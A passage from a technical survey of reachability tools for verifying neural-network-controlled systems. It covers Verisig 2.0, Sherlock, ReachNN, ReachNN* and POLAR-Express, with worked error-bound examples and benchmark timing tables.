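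The Verisig paper also tested how the method scales, using Mountain Car controllers trained with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. The test measured only the time to enclose the network's output. The comparison method replaced each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces and solved a MILP, which would need about 128,000 binary variables for ten layers of 128 neurons. The MILP was faster for small or shallow networks, but its time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig's time grew only linearly, because each additional layer repeats the same kind of calculation.

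### Dropping the differential equations

Flow* encloses a neuron's value at every moment between t = 0 and t = 1, but only the value at t = 1 matters. This is especially wasteful for large inputs, because the power series of tanh(xt) in t converges only for |xt| < π/2. If x = 10, a higher Taylor order helps on the first integration step only if the step is shorter than about 0.16.

Verisig's developers dropped these equations even before Verisig 2.0. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use a Taylor model of each activation function instead:

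1. They bound the neuron's input by an interval.
2. They expand sigmoid or tanh in a Taylor series around the interval's midpoint.
3. They bound the error using Taylor's theorem, which requires a bound on the next derivative over the interval.

The program then substitutes the Taylor model of the neuron's input into this series. It uses the interval from step 1 only to bound the error, so the result still depends on the original state variables. The network remains part of a hybrid system, but its modes no longer take any time.

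In Example B, the second-order series is the same Taylor fit as in the CORA example, but the error bound comes from a formula and needs no sampling. The third derivative of tanh is at most 2/3 on [0.8, 1.2], so the error is at most 0.0009.

Most Mountain Car pieces now took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. For a cruise-control loop, the time per piece fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor because both versions spent much of their time analyzing the plant. In the tests that compared accuracy, the Taylor series also gave much smaller remainders than the differential equations.

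Ivanov and colleagues also compared the new version of Verisig with NNV on the cruise-control loop. NNV's enclosures were two to three times as large at the end of the run, but Verisig took 50 to 100 per cent longer. The researchers attribute the larger enclosures to NNV's switching between set shapes, which Verisig avoids. NNV's looser bounds for smooth activation functions could also have contributed.

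### Preconditioning each layer

Taylor models work less well on larger networks because their remainders grow from layer to layer. Each neuron's series contains powers of its input. Computing these powers means multiplying Taylor models, which scales their remainders by interval bounds on the polynomials. Looser bounds make the remainders grow faster.

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, reduces this growth by preconditioning, a technique already used in tools that analyze the plant. Before each activation layer, it writes the vector of neuron inputs as c + My + N(y) + I, where y contains the original variables scaled to [−1, 1], M contains the linear coefficients, and N contains the higher-order terms. It then factors M into QR, where Q rotates or reflects the axes and R is triangular. It computes the activation functions in the coordinates given by Q and substitutes the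 rest afterwards.

For example, suppose two neurons have inputs a + 0.1b and a − 0.1b, with a and b in [−1, 1]. Their possible values form a thin diagonal rectangle with an area of 0.8. The smallest upright box around it has an area of 4.84, but a box in the rotated coordinates fits the rectangle exactly. The linear terms are a good guide to the rotation because they usually contribute most to the interval bounds.

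The program recombines the two parts after every layer. Keeping them apart would make preconditioning less useful in later layers, because most of the variation would be in the part that the rotation does not affect.

### Shrink wrapping

Even with preconditioning, the remainders can eventually become so large that Taylor models behave like ordinary intervals. Shrink wrapping replaces such a Taylor model with a slightly larger set that has no remainder. Verisig 2.0 uses the simplest version, which encloses the state in a box. If a state variable lies in [a, b], Verisig 2.0 represents it as (a + b)/2 + β(b − a)/2, where β is a new variable between −1 and 1.

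Restarting from the state's interval can help even though it discards the old polynomial. After one step of Example B, the state is about 0.238 + 0.116α + 0.013α², with a remainder of ±0.0009. In the second step, this remainder enters both x and tanh(x), and the two copies add up instead of cancelling. With second-order series and exact polynomial ranges, the next enclosure is about [−0.0010, 0.0176]. If we first replace the state with 0.251 + 0.117β, which covers the same interval, the uncertainty can cancel, and the enclosure becomes about [0.0007, 0.0159], which proves that the state is still positive.

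With several state variables, shrink wrapping too often can make the enclosures larger, because the box brings back the wrapping effect. Verisig 2.0 therefore uses shrink wrapping only when the remainder is larger than 0.000001 and also larger than 1 per cent of the Taylor model's range. In the example, the remainder is just under 0.8 per cent of the range, so Verisig 2.0 would not apply shrink wrapping yet.

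### Measured gains

The main experiment in *Verisig 2.0* used ten plants, some with more than one controller, giving 17 problems. Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of them, while the previous version, which already used Taylor series, verified 11. ReachNN*, which fits polynomials to sampled network outputs, could run on 13 and verified nine. NNV verified none of those 13, which the paper attributes mostly to NNV's focus on ReLU networks.

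The table gives times in seconds for six of the problems. The controller sizes are hidden layers times neurons per layer.

| Problem and controller | Previous version | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable plant, sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 1,063 | 196 | 51 | 31 |
| TORA, sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 136 | 83 | 50 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control, tanh, 3 × 20 | unknown | 1,512 | 529 | failed |
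| Mountain Car, sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 33 | 52 | 48 | not supported |
| Mountain Car, sigmoid, 2 × 200 | unknown | 4,311 | 1,241 | not supported |
| Racing car, tanh, 2 × 64 | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 | not supported |

Ivanov and colleagues report speedups of up to 21 times over the previous version of Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN*, both using 40 cores. On one core, the speedups on the same two problems are about five and 161 times (ReachNN* ran on a graphics processor). Computing a layer's neurons in parallel helps most with wide networks. Parallelism can't explain the racing-car result, where the new version was already 14 times faster than the previous one on a single core. The experiment does not separate the effect of preconditioning from that of shrink wrapping.

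The racing car also shows why support for hybrid plants is useful. Its controller reads 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner while the car turns a corner in a hallway. The formula for each measurement depends on which wall the beam hits, so the scanner model needs several modes. Neither ReachNN* nor NNV could handle such a model.

Large controllers were still difficult. On Mountain Car, the remainders grew much faster with 200 neurons per layer than with 16.

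### ReLU and later uses

The original encoding does not work for ReLU. If g(t) = ReLU(xt), then g(t) = t·ReLU(x) for positive t, so g′ = ReLU(x), which is the value the equation is supposed to compute. A hybrid system could instead use one mode for positive inputs and another for negative ones, but then every unstable neuron could split the analysis in two, as in the exact star algorithm. The Taylor-series version has a different problem because ReLU has no derivative at 0, so Wang and colleagues list Verisig 2.0 as limited to differentiable activation functions.

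In their journal article, Ivanov and colleagues suggest replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish, which is x·sigmoid(x), but leave this to future work. The analysis would be sound only if it included a bound on the error from this replacement. Swish differs from ReLU by up to about 0.28, which could add up to a large error over many neurons. A sharper version, x·sigmoid(kx) with a large k, is closer to ReLU, but its Taylor series converges over a shorter range.

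JuliaReach, NNV and CORA bound the activation functions directly, and Verisig now uses hybrid systems without the activation equations. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) uses Verisig for controllers that choose their inputs by gradient descent instead of with a neural network. At every control step, such a controller starts with a plan of future inputs and improves it a fixed number of times. Each improvement is a mode that takes no time, so the plant's state does not change, just as in the network modes.

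These plans add many variables, and enclosing all of them in one box would lose too much precision. Le and colleagues therefore shrink-wrap the plan separately from the plant, keeping the plan's polynomials and turning only the remainders into new variables. Verisig took about 70 minutes for a six-variable quadrotor and five and a half hours for a cart balancing a pole, each over five seconds of motion. The initial sets were tiny, with the quadrotor's starting position varying by 0.00002 metres in each direction and the cart's by 0.0001 metres.

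## One polynomial fitted to the whole network: Sherlock and ReachNN

Verisig and CORA approximate each neuron separately, so errors build up from layer to layer. Sherlock and ReachNN treat the network as a single function. At every control step, they choose a low-degree polynomial p and an interval I such that the network's output lies in p(x) + I for every state x in the current set. Together, p and I form a Taylor model of the whole controller, however many layers it has. For example, TORA's controller has 300 hidden neurons, but a quadratic polynomial in its four state variables would need only 15 coefficients.

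Both tools use Flow* for the plant and substitute its Taylor model of the current state into p. As in Verisig, the control input can then partly cancel against the state. The polynomial only needs to be accurate on the current set, because the tools fit a new one at the next control step.

Any polynomial can serve as p, but finding I is harder because it must cover the difference between p and the network at every state in the set, including unsampled ones.

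### Regression and optimization in Sherlock

Dutta and colleagues sample states from the current set, run the network on them, and choose the coefficients of the polynomial p that minimize the squared error. Plain least squares often gave large coefficients, which slowed down the error computation. They therefore penalize large coefficients and fit the linear part first, then a purely quadratic part to the remaining error. The samples affect only the choice of p, so a poor sample makes the result looser but not unsound.

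Sherlock finds I by bounding the difference between the network and p. A MILP can describe a ReLU network but not a quadratic polynomial, and solvers that accept both cannot handle even tiny networks. Sherlock therefore replaces p with a piecewise linear function.

1. It picks a state that no box covers yet and linearizes p there.
2. It grows a box around that state for as long as p and its linearization provably differ by at most ε inside the box.
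3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 until the boxes cover the whole set.
4. It uses MILPs, sped up by the local search from Sherlock's range analysis, to find the largest and smallest gap between the network and the piecewise linear function. One binary variable per box selects the linear piece that applies.
5. It widens the resulting interval by ε on both sides.

In Example A, the best quadratic fit to ReLU is p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16. The tangent to p at a point s lies below p by (x − s)²/2, so with ε = 0.02 each box can extend 0.2 on either side of s, and five boxes cover [−1, 1]. Solving the MILPs gives a range of [−0.0625, 0.0775] for ReLU minus the piecewise linear function. Widening this range by 0.02 on each side gives [−0.0825, 0.0975], while the true error of the fit is ±0.0625. The next state therefore lies in [−1.16, 0.145], which proves that the loop avoids x ≤ −1.5 in the first step.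 A smaller ε would tighten the result but require more boxes.

With many state variables, the number of boxes could become very large. Sherlock limits this number by writing p as a sum of parts and linearizing each part separately. If p is quadratic, no part needs more than two variables.

### How Sherlock performed

Dutta and colleagues tested ten loops with two to four state variables, controllers of 56 to 500 neurons, and a small disturbance that varied over time. Two of these loops, TORA and the unicycle, later became competition problems and appear in the 2020 report by Johnson and colleagues. Sherlock analysed nine of the ten loops over 20 to 100 control steps in under a minute each, but the unicycle took 18 minutes.

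Solving the MILPs took 80 per cent of the time on TORA and 93 per cent on a loop whose controller had 500 neurons in two layers. On the unicycle it took less than 1 per cent, and Flow* took nearly all the rest. Regression and piecewise linearization together never took more than 9 per cent.

On TORA's initial set, which is 0.1 wide in each variable, Sherlock's polynomial is about

0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

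plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The error is at most 0.018 in either direction. The linear part varies by about 0.43 over the set, 12 times the width of the error band, so most of the variation in the control input can still cancel against the state.

Dutta and colleagues also computed enclosures for a 17-variable quadrotor over ten seconds. Only nine of the variables had a range of starting values, each 0.01 wide. Larger initial sets cause larger errors or require polynomials of higher degree. They also warn that the enclosures may still blow up if neighbouring runs move apart before they converge.

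### Bernstein polynomials

Sherlock's error bound depends on the MILP description of ReLU. *ReachNN* uses a bound that works for any activation function, as long as the network has a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast its output can change. It also replaces regression with a formula. For a function f on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to d,

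where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. This is a weighted average of the values of f at d + 1 evenly spaced points. The weight of k/d is the probability of getting exactly k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x, so the points near x count most.

With several state variables, ReachNN encloses the current set in a box, rescales the box to the unit cube, and evaluates the network on a grid. The polynomial weights the network's output at each grid point by the product of that point's weights along the axes. As the degrees grow, the polynomial approaches the function being fitted, which must be continuous but can have corners.

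In Example A, the degree-2 polynomial uses the values of ReLU at −1, 0 and 1, which are 0, 0 and 1. Only the last value is nonzero, and its weight is ((x + 1)/2)², so B(x) = (x + 1)²/4. This is the same parabola that CORA can fit. It exceeds ReLU by at most 0.25, so the next state again lies in [−1, 0.25]. The parabola never lies below ReLU because ReLU is convex and, as *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) points out, the Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function.

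### Two error bounds

A tool does not know the true error of a whole network's polynomial in advance, so ReachNN derives a bound from L. For a box with m variables and longest side w, the error is at most

(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · w,

where d₁ to dₘ are the degrees in each variable. In Example A, L = 1, w = 2 and d = 2, so the bound is about 0.707, nearly three times the true error. The next state then lies in [−1.707, 0.707], which is too loose to rule out x ≤ −1.5.

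The degree must quadruple to halve this bound. In Example A, the bound falls to 0.25 only at degree 16, where the true error is about 0.098. The bound is looser still for smooth functions, because L doesn't reflect how little their slope varies. In Example B, the true error at degree 2 is about 0.006, but the formula gives 0.079 even with the smallest valid L.

ReachNN's second bound is usually much tighter. The tool cuts the box into a grid of cells and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell. The bound is the largest of these differences plus L times the diagonal of a cell. No point in a cell is more than half a diagonal from the centre, and over that distance the network and the polynomial can each change by at most L times half the diagonal.

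| Error bound for the degree-2 polynomial in Example A | Error | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | ±0.707 | [−1.707, 0.707] |
| 20 cells | ±0.326 | [−1.326, 0.326] |
| 200 cells | ±0.258 | [−1.258, 0.258] |
| True error, as a symmetric interval | ±0.25 | [−1.25, 0.25] |
| True error, one-sided | 0 to 0.25 too high | [−1, 0.25] |

The argument for the second bound needs a correction when there are several variables. In one variable, a Bernstein polynomial never has a larger Lipschitz constant than the function it approximates. *ReachNN* assumes the same for m variables, but the constant can then be up to √m times as large. For example, the distance from the origin, capped at 1, has Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit square. Its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is x + y − xy, whose gradient at the origin has length √2. With four state variables, the term that ReachNN adds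 for the cell diagonal may therefore have to be 1.5 times as large. In practice the computed L is often an overestimate, which may hide the problem but does not repair the proof.

### The number of samples

To keep the added term below a chosen δ, ReachNN needs L·wⱼ·√m/δ cells, rounded up, along each side of length wⱼ. The total number of cells is the product of these counts over all sides. The table shows the number of cells for L = 10, sides of 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

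| State variables | Cells per side | Samples per control step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | about 20,000 |
| 3 | 174 | about 5.3 million |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 245 | about 216 trillion |

Halving δ doubles the number of cells per side, which multiplies the total by 4 for two variables and by 64 for six. ReachNN uses only L and the network's outputs at sampled points, so it can handle any mix of activation functions. But with only this information, it has to sample the whole box densely, which limits how many inputs it can handle. Huang and colleagues, several of whom also developed ReachNN, write that fitting the whole network at once does not scale beyond a few inputs. Sherlock avoids the dense grid because its solver uses the network's structure, but it only works for ReLU networks.

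### Computing the Lipschitz constant

ReachNN computes one constant for each layer and multiplies them. For a layer of ReLU or tanh neurons, a valid constant is the norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For sigmoid, a quarter of the norm is enough, because sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

ReachNN tightens these constants by first bounding each neuron's input. It then uses the steepest slope within that range and ignores ReLU neurons that stay inactive. In Example B, the input range [0.8, 1.2] lowers the constant for tanh from 1 to about 0.559.

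The product of the layer norms can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant, because it ignores cancellation between neurons. The two-neuron controller u = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. The excess can multiply over many layers. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses a convex program to compute accurate Lipschitz bounds in chosen directions before the analysis starts. It encloses the reachable set directly with these bounds, without fitting a polynomial, and splits the input set to reduce the error.

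### ReachNN's results and the move to a GPU

The ReachNN paper tested six plants with two to four state variables, each with a ReLU, a sigmoid, a tanh and a mixed controller. ReachNN proved that the loop reaches its goal in 16 of the 24 cases, including four of the six with mixed controllers, a type that neither Sherlock nor Verisig could handle. The other tools were much faster where they applied. Sherlock proved all six ReLU cases and was 7 to about 450 times as fast as ReachNN.

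Verisig and ReachNN each proved six of the 12 sigmoid and tanh cases, four of which both proved. On the TORA plant with sigmoid and tanh controllers, ReachNN returned "no", while Verisig proved that the loop reaches the goal. The "no" is best read as "unknown" because ReachNN derived it from an enclosure, not from a violating run.

The polynomials fitted well. On a box 0.2 wide in each of two variables, the sampled errors were around 10⁻¹² for a ReLU controller and 10⁻⁴ for sigmoid and tanh. In the verification runs on the same problem, ReachNN used error bounds of about 0.009 and 0.02, so most of the looseness came from proving the error bound rather than from the polynomial.

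The samples do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can evaluate many of them at once. *ReachNN** (2020) made this change and reports speedups of 7 to 422 times. The two papers list different error settings for some problems, so the processor may not account for the whole gain. These are times in seconds for three of the ReLU controllers:

| Plant | Sherlock | ReachNN | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|
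| x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁ | 41 | 3,184 | 26 |
| x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³, x₂′ = u | 3 | 128 | 5 |
| TORA, four state variables | 33 | 7,842 | 1,126 |

With two state variables, the faster sampling made ReachNN* competitive with Sherlock. With four, it was still over 30 times slower.

### Retraining the controller

A smaller Lipschitz constant reduces both the error bound and the number of samples. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues therefore train a new network to imitate the original while lowering the constant. They need only the original network's outputs, not its training data.

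Training has two objectives, to match the original outputs and to bring the constant close to a target. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights affects it most. If the two gradients broadly agree, the program moves along the bisector of the angle between them. If they conflict, it normally gives priority to accuracy by following the part of the accuracy gradient that leaves the constant unchanged.

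To show why the constant matters, Fan and colleagues trained controllers with different constants for the same two-variable plant. ReachNN proved the reach property in 1,063 seconds when the constant was 9.34. At 100 it returned "unknown" after 6,668 seconds, and at 390 it had covered only five control steps after 13 hours. Verisig doesn't use the constant, but its enclosures also grew faster when the constant was larger. Sherlock took six seconds and succeeded every time, but its controllers had constants of at most 93.6, so the test does not show how it would perform at 390.

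ReachNN* includes this retraining as an option. With one mixed controller, it returned "unknown" after 12,718 seconds. After retraining, it proved in 103 seconds that the loop reaches its goal and avoids an obstacle. Retraining took about 245 seconds on average across the benchmarks.

The proof covers only the retrained network. In this example, training allowed a regression error of up to 0.4 between it and the original, so the original may behave differently. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the retrained network and check that it still performs well enough.

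## Taylor models carried through the network layer by layer: POLAR

ReachNN fits its polynomial by sampling a whole box of states, so the number of samples it needs grows rapidly with the number of state variables. POLAR, which several of the same researchers developed, fits a separate polynomial to each neuron's activation function. That function takes a single number as input, so each fit has one variable, however many state variables the plant has.

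With the settings in the earlier table, ReachNN needs 1.6 billion samples per control step for four state variables. Sampling each neuron separately takes far fewer. If a tanh neuron's input ranges over an interval of width 1, 100 samples keep the margin that the tool adds for unsampled points at 0.01, because the slope of tanh is at most 1. At that rate, 300 such neurons need 30,000 samples. Errors build up from layer to layer, so each neuron may need a smaller margin than the network as a whole, but halving the margin only doubles the number of samples. The polynomials are also smaller, since a Bernstein polynomial of degree 4 in a single variable has five coefficients, while one of degree 4 in each of four variables has 625.

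### Two faults of plain Taylor-model arithmetic

Verisig also uses Taylor series to go through the network neuron by neuron. Huang and colleagues point out that this approach cannot handle ReLU over an interval that contains its corner, and that its remainders can grow too fast from layer to layer. The last version of Verisig has both faults.

A sigmoid network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output illustrates the second fault. Plain Taylor-model arithmetic gave remainders of about 10²³ in the first hidden layer, although a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. With Bernstein polynomials, the remainder at the network's output was ±0.132.

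The figure of 10²³ probably comes more from how the program computed its remainders than from Taylor polynomials themselves. Because no weight in the example exceeds 3, Taylor's theorem bounds the error of a second-order fit at less than 20 for each neuron in that layer. That bound is still far too large to be useful, so the example does show that Taylor fits fail on wide ranges, as in the CORA section. The Bernstein result is usable but coarse, since its remainder covers about a quarter of the sigmoid's range.

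### One layer at a time

The state at the start of a control step is a Taylor model in the variables of the initial set. POLAR carries it through each layer as follows.

1. It applies the layer's weights and constants, which gives a Taylor model of every neuron's input.
2. It bounds each input by an interval [a, b].
3. It fits a polynomial to the activation function on [a, b], either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial.
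4. It bounds the error of that polynomial on [a, b].
5. It substitutes the Taylor model of the input into the polynomial and adds the error to the remainder.
6. It removes the terms above a chosen order and adds their range to the remainder.

After the last layer, the control input is a Taylor model in the same variables as the state, so their polynomial parts can cancel when Flow* encloses the plant's motion.

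For a Bernstein polynomial, step 4 applies ReachNN's sampled error bound to one neuron at a time. The gap in ReachNN's proof does not matter here because it arises only with several variables.

Bernstein polynomials are safer than Taylor polynomials on wide ranges but converge slowly on narrow ones. In Example B, the second-order Taylor polynomial of tanh on [0.8, 1.2] has an error below 0.001, while the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 has an error of about 0.006. This contradicts the claim that Bernstein polynomials are always more accurate than Taylor polynomials of the same order, which Huang and colleagues gave in their 2021 manuscript as the reason for using them for every activation function.

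Wang and colleagues describe a version that computes both and keeps the one that gives the smaller remainder after step 5. Comparing only the errors from step 4 would not be enough, because the polynomial also multiplies the remainder from the previous layer. In their example, two cubic polynomials approximate sigmoid, and the incoming remainder is ±0.1. The second polynomial's error band is nearly twice as wide as the first's, but its linear coefficient is slightly smaller, 0.24855 instead of 0.25. They report remainders of about ±0.047 for the first polynomial and ±0.025 for the second. A hand calculation gives only about ±0.0256 for the first, so the second's remainder is still smaller, but by less than 2 per cent.

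### Example B, step by step

In Example B, the plant is x′ = u, the controller is u = −tanh(x), and the initial set is [0.8, 1.2]. We write the state as x = 1 + 0.2α, with α in [−1, 1], and use a first-order Taylor polynomial at 1.

The value of tanh at 1 is 0.7616, and its slope there is 1 − 0.7616² = 0.4200. Taylor's theorem gives

tanh(x) = 0.7616 + 0.4200(x − 1) + R, where R = ½·tanh″(s)·(x − 1)²

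for some s between 1 and x. The second derivative is −2t(1 − t²), with t = tanh(s). On [0.8, 1.2] it is always negative, and it is largest in size at 0.8, where it is −0.7425. Since (x − 1)² is at most 0.04, R lies between −½ · 0.7425 · 0.04 = −0.0149 and 0.

With x − 1 = 0.2α, the controller's Taylor model has the polynomial −0.7616 − 0.0840α and the remainder [0, 0.0149]. Adding the state gives

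x + u = 0.2384 + 0.1160α + [0, 0.0149].

The coefficient of α is 0.2 − 0.084, so the control cancels 42 per cent of the state's variation. The computed bounds on the next state are [0.122, 0.369]. The true set is [0.136, 0.366], and the interval result is [−0.034, 0.536].

A Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 is the straight line between the function's endpoints. In this example the line fits slightly better than the Taylor polynomial, but the sampled error bound removes this advantage.

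| First-order fit to tanh on [0.8, 1.2] | Width of the error band | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor polynomial at 1 | 0.0149 | [0.122, 0.369] |
| Bernstein, exact one-sided error | 0.0128 | [0.123, 0.366] |
| Bernstein, error bound from 100 samples | 0.0300 | [0.121, 0.381] |

Tanh is concave on this range, so the line never lies above it and the true error has only one sign. The sampled bound is symmetric about zero, which makes the band more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

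### ReLU without samples

POLAR-Express, the 2023 version of the tool, removes this waste for ReLU. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial p never lies below it and the error again has only one sign. Wang and colleagues show that, for an unstable neuron, the gap between p and ReLU is always widest at 0. The slope of p lies between 0 and 1, so as the input increases, the gap grows until 0, where ReLU is flat, and shrinks after 0, where ReLU has slope 1.

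The largest error is therefore p(0), which the program finds by evaluating the polynomial once. It then shifts p down by p(0)/2 and uses ±p(0)/2 as the remainder.

In Example A, p(0) is 0.25 at degree 2, so the error band is 0.25 wide. ReachNN's band for the same polynomial was still about twice as wide with 200 samples. Higher degrees help only slowly:

| Degree of the Bernstein polynomial | Width of the error band | Next state in Example A |
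|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0.25 | [−1, 0.25] |
| 4 | 0.188 | [−1, 0.188] |
| 8 | 0.137 | [−1, 0.137] |

The first row matches the zonotope relaxation because the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial is the upper edge of the zonotope's parallelogram. The lower end is exact at every degree, so each fit proves that the loop avoids x ≤ −1.5 in the first step.

Bernstein polynomials also have narrower error bands on lopsided ranges than the parabola that CORA can use. On [−1, 9], the error band of the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is 0.81 wide, less than half the width of the parabola's and slightly narrower than the linear fit's.

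### Symbolic remainders

The remainders of a layer's neurons form a box, and each weight matrix turns that box into a tilted shape. Enclosing the shape in a new box after each layer causes the wrapping effect inside the network. POLAR delays this step with symbolic remainders. It stores the original box with the matrix to be applied to it, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers before computing any range.

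Let W be the weight matrix of layer i, and let Q be the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients of its neurons' polynomials. A remainder that enters the layer is multiplied by Φᵢ = QW. After two layers it has been multiplied by Φ₂Φ₁, and computing a separate box for each layer can greatly overestimate the size of this product.

For example, take two layers of two neurons each, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ both map (a, b) to ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2). The incoming remainders r₁ and r₂ are each within ±0.1. Each layer adds a new error within ±0.01 at each neuron. We call these errors e₁ and e₂ in the first layer and f₁ and f₂ in the second.

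After the first layer, the errors are (r₁ + r₂)/2 + e₁ and (r₁ − r₂)/2 + e₂, both within ±0.11. A program that replaces them with intervals at this point must treat them as independent. For the second layer, it computes (0.11 + 0.11)/2 + 0.01, which gives an error bound of ±0.12 for each neuron.

With symbols, the first neuron's error after the second layer is

r₁/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/2 + f₁,

because r₂ cancels. This lies within 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 = ±0.07. The second neuron's error is r₂/2 + (e₁ − e₂)/2 + f₂, which has the same range. The band has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.14. If the network had ten such layers, intervals would give ±0.20 and symbols about ±0.042.

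Only the linear part of each polynomial can be treated this way. The program still bounds the effect of the higher powers with intervals and adds that bound to the layer's new error. Symbols also help only when layers have several neurons, since a single neuron leaves nothing to cancel. Within one pass through the network, they would change nothing in Examples A and B.

Verisig 2.0 addresses the same problem by preconditioning. Its rotated boxes fit long, thin sets better, while POLAR's symbolic remainders keep the exact linear image of every earlier box until the network's last layer. On the small problems with smooth controllers that Wang and colleagues tested, the two tools produced almost the same sets. On larger problems, Verisig 2.0 produced much bigger sets or completed fewer steps. The tools also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of symbolic remainders.

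### What happens at the next control step

The algorithm in the POLAR-Express paper replaces all the stored symbols with one box at the end of each pass through the network, so a network error from one control step enters the next as an ordinary interval.

Example B shows how much this loosens the enclosure. After the first step, the state is 0.2384 + 0.1160α plus a remainder in [0, 0.0149]. In the second step, this remainder appears in both x and the input to tanh, whose slope near the middle of the set is about 0.94, so about 94 per cent of the error would cancel in the true loop. Interval arithmetic adds the two contributions instead, and with another first-order fit at the midpoint, the enclosure becomes about [−0.016, 0.031]. Keeping the first remainder as a symbol would give about [−0.002, 0.017]. The true set is [0.0008, 0.0156].

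The tighter result is well under half as wide as the looser one, but it still narrowly fails to prove that the state stays positive, because a first-order fit is too crude. The symbolic zonotopes discussed with JuliaReach keep their labels from one control step to the next, and Verisig 2.0's shrink wrapping does something similar by turning a large remainder into a new variable.

### What POLAR-Express gained

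POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR, on a loop with three state variables and a ReLU controller of three layers with 100 neurons each. With otherwise equal settings, its flowpipe was also tighter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the new treatment of ReLU. They did not test POLAR-Express without symbolic remainders, so the worked example above illustrates what these can save but not how much they save in practice.

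The other change is multi-threading, which lets the program compute the Taylor models of a layer's neurons in parallel. The table gives the seconds spent on the network with one thread and with 12, on a processor with six cores. The last column gives the time spent on the plant, which multi-threading does not reduce.

| Loop | Controller | Network, one thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
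| Two state variables | ReLU, 2 × 20 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Same plant | tanh, 2 × 20 | 2.6 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| Three state variables | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Attitude control | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | tanh, 2 × 64 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 809.4 | 316.8 | 197.6 |

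On the first loop, managing the threads took longer than the computation. The quadrotor gained most from multithreading, but its total time fell only by roughly half, from about 1,007 seconds to 529. The first two rows also show how much work the new ReLU treatment avoids, since with one thread the tanh controller took nearly 30 times as long as the ReLU controller of the same size. For controllers without ReLU neurons, single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR.

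POLAR-Express also accepts rules before and after the network, each consisting of a condition and a formula. Such a rule can turn the network's outputs into one of several fixed actions. A condition may hold for only some of the states in a Taylor model, and those states generally do not form a Taylor model themselves. The program therefore narrows the range of the initial variables. If the state x equals x₀, with x₀ in [−1, 1], the condition x ≥ 0 narrows the range to [0, 1]. In general, some states that violate the condition remain, so the resulting enclosure is sound but loose.

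This made it possible to analyse the quadrotor with eight fixed actions from Verisig's case study. POLAR-Express proved the safety property for a sixteenth of the original starting area in 13 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 961 seconds.

### Where the time goes

The fits have one variable each, but the Taylor models that pass through them still have as many variables as the initial set. Their size depends on the number of state variables n and the order k. A full polynomial has (n + k)!/(n!·k!) terms:

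| State variables | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 924 |
| 12 | 91 | 1,820 | 18,564 |

Every neuron has a polynomial of this kind, and substituting it into a degree-4 fit means multiplying it by itself several times. A lower order saves time but moves more terms into the remainder. With the fixed-size Taylor models of Shen and Chou, the total storage for the state variables grows only with n².

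The attitude-control and quadrotor controllers both have three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, but the attitude-control plant has six state variables and the quadrotor has 12. With one thread, the network analysis took 80 times as long for the quadrotor. The number of control steps and the accuracy settings may account for part of the difference.

The number of fits grows with the number of neurons, while the work of applying the weights grows with the number of weights, which grows roughly as the square of the layer width. Two of the loops with three state variables and ten control steps show the combined effect. One has a sigmoid controller with two layers of 20 neurons, and the other has three layers of 100. The larger controller has 7.5 times as many neurons and over 40 times as many weights, and its analysis took about 22 times as long.

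Symbolic remainders require extra computation. At each layer, the program multiplies the stored matrix of every earlier layer by the new one, so the number of matrix multiplications grows with the square of the network's depth. A controller with three hidden layers and an output layer needs six, while one with ten hidden layers and an output layer needs 55. The matrices are as large as the widest layers, and multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices with the standard algorithm takes a million scalar multiplications.

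Wang and colleagues expect the number of state variables, the length of the control step and the number of steps to be the main obstacles to larger problems. A long control step gives the plant more time to bend the set, and the polynomials capture less of its shape. The interval remainders also feed back into the loop at each step, as in the second step of Example B. Faster analysis of the network alone would not remove either difficulty.

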